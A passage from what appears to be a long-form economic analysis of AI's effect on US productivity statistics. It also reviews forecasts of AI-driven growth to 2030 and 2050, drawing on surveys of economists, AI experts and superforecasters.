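Luck tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted which industries became more productive or had slower growth in hours worked. This is good evidence against a large effect by 2024, but weak evidence about 2026, because firms used AI much less in 2024 and coding agents were not yet common.

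Syverson's result depends heavily on retail, a sector that uses little AI but whose productivity accelerated sharply. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation between AI use and faster productivity growth and makes chance a much less likely explanation. Syverson admits that this is "thin statistical ice", because with so few sectors, the choice of which one to drop can greatly change the result.

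The strongest recent figures come from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. In the whole economy it rose 2.2 percent, compared with an average of 1.2 percent.

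The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth in 7 percent of the economy add about 0.4 points to national growth. That would be more than a third of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average.

AI could have produced those six points in two ways. Programmers and editors may be getting more done with it. But the sector also sells AI and runs data centres, which need a lot of equipment and very few people, so each new data centre raises the sector's output per worker even if none of its programmers work any faster. Ma (2026) reports in Fortune that Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics saw a large contribution from AI in similar figures, because technology companies produced more with fewer staff in the third quarter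 of 2025. That increase could also have come from faster work, new data centres or both.

Morgan Stanley's result can also be interpreted in more than one way. The bank attributes the improvement in exposed industries mainly to higher output and capital deepening, with early signs of AI replacing workers in some areas, according to *海外研选日报1109* (2026), an investment research digest from the Chinese news agency 财联社. The capital deepening may again be investment in data centres. An industry's exposure also measures how much of its work AI could do, which can be much more than firms use it for.

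The results become more favourable to AI as the data get more recent, as one would expect if its effect were small but growing. However, the analyses use different methods and groups of industries, so the pattern could disappear if someone applied a single method to the whole period.

### Furman's and Mihov's readings

Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who modelled the effects of the data centre boom, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. That is about a tenth of the 5 percent by which output per hour exceeds its earlier trend, and close to the 0.3 or 0.4 percent TFP gain that Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply for mid-2026. Those inputs are rough and Furman's figure is one economist's judgement, so their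 agreement is only mildly reassuring. Furman wrote in November that the signs are visible "if you squint" but debatable.

Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use AI and have seen few results so far. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Large gains at a few firms can have only a small effect on national productivity. If firms producing a tenth of output became 10 percent more productive, firms producing a fifth of it became 2 percent less productive, and the rest did not change, the total would rise by 0.6 percent.

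He is optimistic because the first two groups can learn from the third, even if AI models stop improving. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, and rejects Silicon Valley's talk of 10 percent. Growth is already close to 2.5 percent, so reaching that figure would be weak evidence for his forecast. Growth that stays there once firms can no longer raise output by working their employees and machines harder would be better evidence.

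Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, does not think AI has had a visible effect on the economy as a whole. He told Yicai that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. He calculated that TFP fell in 2026, meaning that the same workers and equipment produced less. He accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields, but sees no "AI miracle" and thinks it would be reckless to cut interest rates in the hope of one.

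Mihov's calculation agrees with the San Francisco Fed's data for the first half of 2026, but he made it before the strong third quarter. The calculation is good evidence against a large AI effect on TFP but weak evidence against a small one, because a gain of half a point spread over several years would be undetectable in a measure that moves by several points from one quarter to the next. Furman and Mihov could therefore both be right about the past, and their disagreement is over how much to expect next.

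### What the statistics miss

Official productivity figures miss some of AI's benefits. The largest omission may be the complementary investment that produces the J-curve. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where AI is on that curve, so we can't tell from weak official figures whether there are hidden gains.

Free services are a second gap in the statistics. Someone who pays an accountant $200 to prepare a tax return adds $200 to GDP. If a free chatbot does the job instead and the person spends the $200 on restaurant meals, GDP stays the same, even though the person now has both. This matters more for measuring living standards than for measuring business productivity, because when a firm uses a free chatbot to produce more of what it sells, the extra sales enter GDP.

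The third difficulty is measuring changes in quality. When a software company adds an AI assistant to its product and raises the price by 10 percent, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase pays for a better product. If they treat all of it as inflation, measured output does not change, even if the assistant is worth the full 10 percent to customers and output has really risen by that much. Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may partly explain the recent rise in software prices, so this error could already be affecting the data.

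The main official productivity series also covers only businesses, so it excludes government and non-profit organisations, including state schools and many hospitals. If AI halves the time a state school teacher spends preparing lessons, the series will not reflect it.

These gaps in measurement are not new. Web searches and online maps were free in the 2010s, when productivity growth was slow, and firms reorganised around computers long before chatbots existed. Unmeasured output can hide an acceleration in productivity only if the unmeasured amount is growing faster than before. That is plausible for spending on AI, which has risen very quickly, but nobody has measured that spending well enough to correct the totals.

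### How large an effect must be to stand out

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a small AI effect could remain hidden for decades. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, a speech by the president of the New York Fed, puts the range at minus 2 to 7 percent a year, around an average of just over 2 percent. A typical deviation of about 1.5 points from the average would fit that range. Averaging over more years reduces the noise, so a rough rule for when an AI effect becomes distinguishable from chance is:

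**years needed ≈ (2 × 1.5 ÷ extra growth per year)²**

The table applies the rule to some of the forecasts.

| Extra growth per year | Similar to | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | The CBO's forecast | 900 |
| 0.5 points | Dynan and colleagues' illustrative scenarios | 36 |
| 1 point | Furman's forecast | 9 |
| 1.5 points | Goldman Sachs's forecast | 4 |
| 3 points | Twice Goldman Sachs's forecast | 1 |

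The rule assumes that each year is independent and that the old growth rate is known. Bad years often follow good ones as temporary effects reverse, which would shorten the wait, but uncertainty about the old rate would lengthen it. Still, national totals will never show whether a forecast as small as the CBO's is right, while explosive growth would be obvious almost immediately.

Past changes in productivity growth took years to recognise. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the government's economic advisers lowered their estimates of the trend only gradually and made the largest cut in 1979. According to Williams, professional forecasters also took several years to recognise the acceleration of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

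Economists can use statistical models to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of high productivity growth, but the result depends on the data they choose. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), using data to the end of 2025, estimates a probability of 57 percent from output per hour and 21 percent from total factor productivity. St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) gives his staff's estimate for early 2026 as 25 percent in his speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*.

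The San Francisco economists then ran their model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. The results were similarly unclear, with output per hour again more encouraging than TFP. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism. The test shows that the signal can be unclear at the start of a boom, but they chose a case that they knew had turned out to be a boom. Judging the odds today also requires knowing how often similar signals faded.

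Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth would not show that AI caused it. Average growth has varied between about 1.5 and 3 percent over long periods since the Second World War, so other forces can change it by as much as Furman or Goldman Sachs expects from AI. Economists would need to find that productivity had grown faster at firms using AI heavily than at similar firms using it little, and that the difference was large enough to explain the national acceleration.

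## What forecasters expect by 2030 and 2050

We can't yet tell from national statistics how much AI will add to growth, so researchers have asked people to forecast it. In the most detailed survey, economists expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economy to grow only slightly faster. Some AI specialists expect far larger changes within a year or two.

### The survey and its three scenarios

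*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

Participants read descriptions of three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030, and judged how likely each was. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone used AI for it. The table gives some of the examples and the economists' average probabilities.

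| Scenario | Research | Freelance software work | Robots | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Half of jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
| Rapid | Does years of research in months or days | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Help in any home or factory | 14% |

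Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. Participants then forecast average GDP growth over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050, first overall and then for each scenario. These are the median answers, in percent a year.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
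| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even if AI advances rapidly. The median economist was unsure, however, giving a range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 in that scenario and a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 7 percent. If growth matched economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress, the American economy would be about 25 percent larger in 2050 than if it matched their overall forecasts.

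The overall forecast of 2.5 percent is close to the 2.4 percent a year that GDP grew from 2021 to 2025, but about a percentage point higher than the two official forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s, which are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists in the survey also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050, or to 55 percent if AI advances rapidly. By comparing the slow and rapid scenarios, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI.

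With fewer people working, output per hour has to grow faster to produce the same GDP growth. Labour productivity was growing by 1.9 percent a year when the survey began. Economists expect it to grow by 2.0 percent a year before 2030 and 2.5 percent before 2050, or by 3.2 and 4.0 percent if AI progresses rapidly. By 2050, they expect growth about half a percentage point faster than in 2025, near the lower end of the forecasts from economists who compare AI to electricity. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect it to be about two points faster, more than Goldman Sachs forecasts.

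### Why economists expect so little from very capable AI

In their written explanations, economists most often said that firms would take a long time to adopt AI, as they did with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, reports that the most optimistic fifth of participants tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

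Another answer in the survey shows how slow economists expect adoption to be. They think people will use generative AI in 8 percent of working hours in 2030 if progress is slow, and in 24 percent if it is rapid. Their forecasts for labour productivity growth in the two scenarios differ by 1.2 percentage points a year, or about 6 percent over five years. Dividing one difference by the other gives the implied gain in each hour of AI use:

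**6 ÷ (24.2 − 8.0) ≈ 0.37**

In logarithms, this is in the middle of the plausible range for AI tools in 2026, which is 0.3 to 0.45. The economists' answers therefore imply that AI that outperforms people at most tasks would help about as much per hour of use as today's tools. The economists were not asked for this figure, and bottleneck tasks could partly explain why it is no higher. But AI that works alone would add output without anyone spending time using it, so the growth forecast looks low for the scenario described.

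### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues also measured why economists' forecasts vary. They divided the variance in forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
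| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI is about 50 times as large as disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The median economist expects growth of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Becoming certain of rapid AI would raise a typical economist's overall forecast by 0.8 points, from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. But even the middle half of economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario spans 1.6 points, from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

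The METR economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), in which he compared 14 published forecasts. He argued that the forecasters mostly agree about the economics but make different assumptions about how capable AI will become. Acemoglu, for example, estimates the effect of tools much like those of 2023, while Epoch AI assumes in its model that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

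Both conclusions can be right, because Cunningham compared forecasts about different kinds of AI, while Karger and colleagues asked everyone about the same three scenarios. The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* lists the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption as sources of disagreement.

The survey result also depends on the economists' belief that AI's abilities make little difference to growth. If rapid AI adds only about a percentage point to growth, disagreement about its likelihood can't change the overall forecast much. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 6 and 8 percent with rapid AI and about 2 percent without it. One thinks rapid AI has a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent. Their disagreement about that chance accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and their disagreement about growth within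 each scenario accounts for only 3 percent. Among people who expect explosive growth from capable AI, disagreement about when it will arrive would matter even more.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one participant might imagine AI that barely meets the description while another imagines AI far beyond it. The calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because participants' explanations suggested they understood the scenarios similarly.

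### When AI might match or replace experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also has a panel of experts who forecast AI's progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century.

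The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects a different milestone much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down.

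The first milestone is much harder than the second. It requires AI to beat most professionals in every office occupation, so AI reaches it only when it surpasses professionals in the hardest occupation. If AI surpassed accountants, programmers and lawyers in 2030 but took until 2050 to surpass diplomats, it would reach the milestone in 2050, long after the economy had changed. The second milestone only requires AI to be good at AI research, where a computer can check many of the results.

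AI could therefore reach the second milestone in 2027 and the first in 2050. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so they do disagree with the panel.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot in a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier. Until November, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

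Lifland and colleagues changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They calculated from this that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought the total speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that AI does not yet improve AI research enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. There is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but weaker evidence for any particular year.

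### Forecasts from before and after late 2026

Most of these forecasts predate the rapid progress of the second half of 2026.

| Forecast | When people made it | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey | October 2025 to February 2026 | Rapid scenario by 2030 | 10% chance (median) |
| Economists on the institute's panel | February to March 2026 | Rapid scenario by 2030 | 20% chance (median) |
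| All experts on the institute's panel | April to May 2026 | AI beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

Since Karger and colleagues began their survey, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5 to 41 percent. On METR's software tasks, AI already succeeds at least half the time on work that takes a person a day, which is roughly the slow scenario's standard for 2030. If progress continued at the same pace, in about a year AI would succeed on nine in ten tasks that take a person five days, which is close to the moderate scenario's standard. Robots are progressing more slowly, but a 39 percent chance of the slow scenario now looks too high.

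Expecting more capable AI may not change economists' growth forecasts much, though. Economists on the institute's panel thought rapid AI progress was twice as likely as those in the main survey did, but both groups' median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5 percent. The two groups contain different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 still expected ordinary growth over the next few years. They most often dated the next recession to 2029 or later and thought a collapse in AI spending would be its most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

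The public expects slower progress than people who build AI. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares an August survey of 10,980 American adults with answers from the company's staff. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. This pattern fits Cunningham's account better than Karger and colleagues', although the question was about science rather than economic growth.

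### What interest rates reveal about investors

Investors also make forecasts, in effect, when they decide how much to pay for bonds. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is:

**real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)**

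Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and aversion is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives a rate of 11 percent.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, notes that rates had not risen this way by October 2025. He also cites a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus looked for other signs of an approaching singularity, such as accelerating growth and a rising share of income going to capital, and found little evidence of them.

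The interest rate evidence can rule out only some expectations. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance of explosive growth and otherwise expect no change. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years would be worth almost nothing to them if growth exploded, because they would already be so rich, but it would keep its usual value otherwise. Its price should therefore fall by at most 10 percent. The most that the 30-year interest rate could rise is:

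**−ln(1 − probability of explosive growth) ÷ 30**

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth would add 0.35 percentage points to interest rates, a 25 percent chance 1 point and a 50 percent chance 2.3 points. Government borrowing, central banks and spending on data centres can easily move rates by a third of a point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors in 2025 did not think explosive growth was likely, but they can't be used to tell whether investors gave it a 10 percent chance. Investors may also have changed their minds since, and they have no special record of predicting new technologies.

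### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI much more often than they have overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July.

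Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favourable to them, counting four misses among five settled predictions, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. But it selects the loudest public predictions, which are more likely than most to be exaggerated.

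Forecasters have done better on the economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who made the same forecast, points out that they were right. This is only weak evidence for economists' caution, because many people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s would also have expected little effect by 2026, as would Acemoglu and economists who compare AI to electricity.

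People who work on AI tend to make the highest growth forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 percent a year and a forecast of 30 percent or more by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. AI companies need investors to believe in large future profits, so their leaders have a reason to be optimistic about growth. They also see new models before anyone else, which may explain why they have predicted AI's abilities better than outsiders, but this helps them little in predicting how quickly hospitals or builders will adopt AI.

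Forecasts also depend heavily on the question asked. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' median date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but their median date for AI that can fully automate every occupation was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). People who expect much better AI can still give this answer if they think daily life will change slowly.

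Karger and colleagues note that their survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards those rates. About 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known. They weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited. This made little difference, but it can't correct for other ways participants might be unusual.

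Forecasts about the rapid scenario are the hardest to judge because they are conditional on something else happening first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they handle conditional ones. It is also unclear how well human forecasters can predict the effects of this scenario, because no economy has ever had AI that could do most of its work. If the rapid scenario doesn't happen by 2030, nobody will be able to check how much growth it would have brought.
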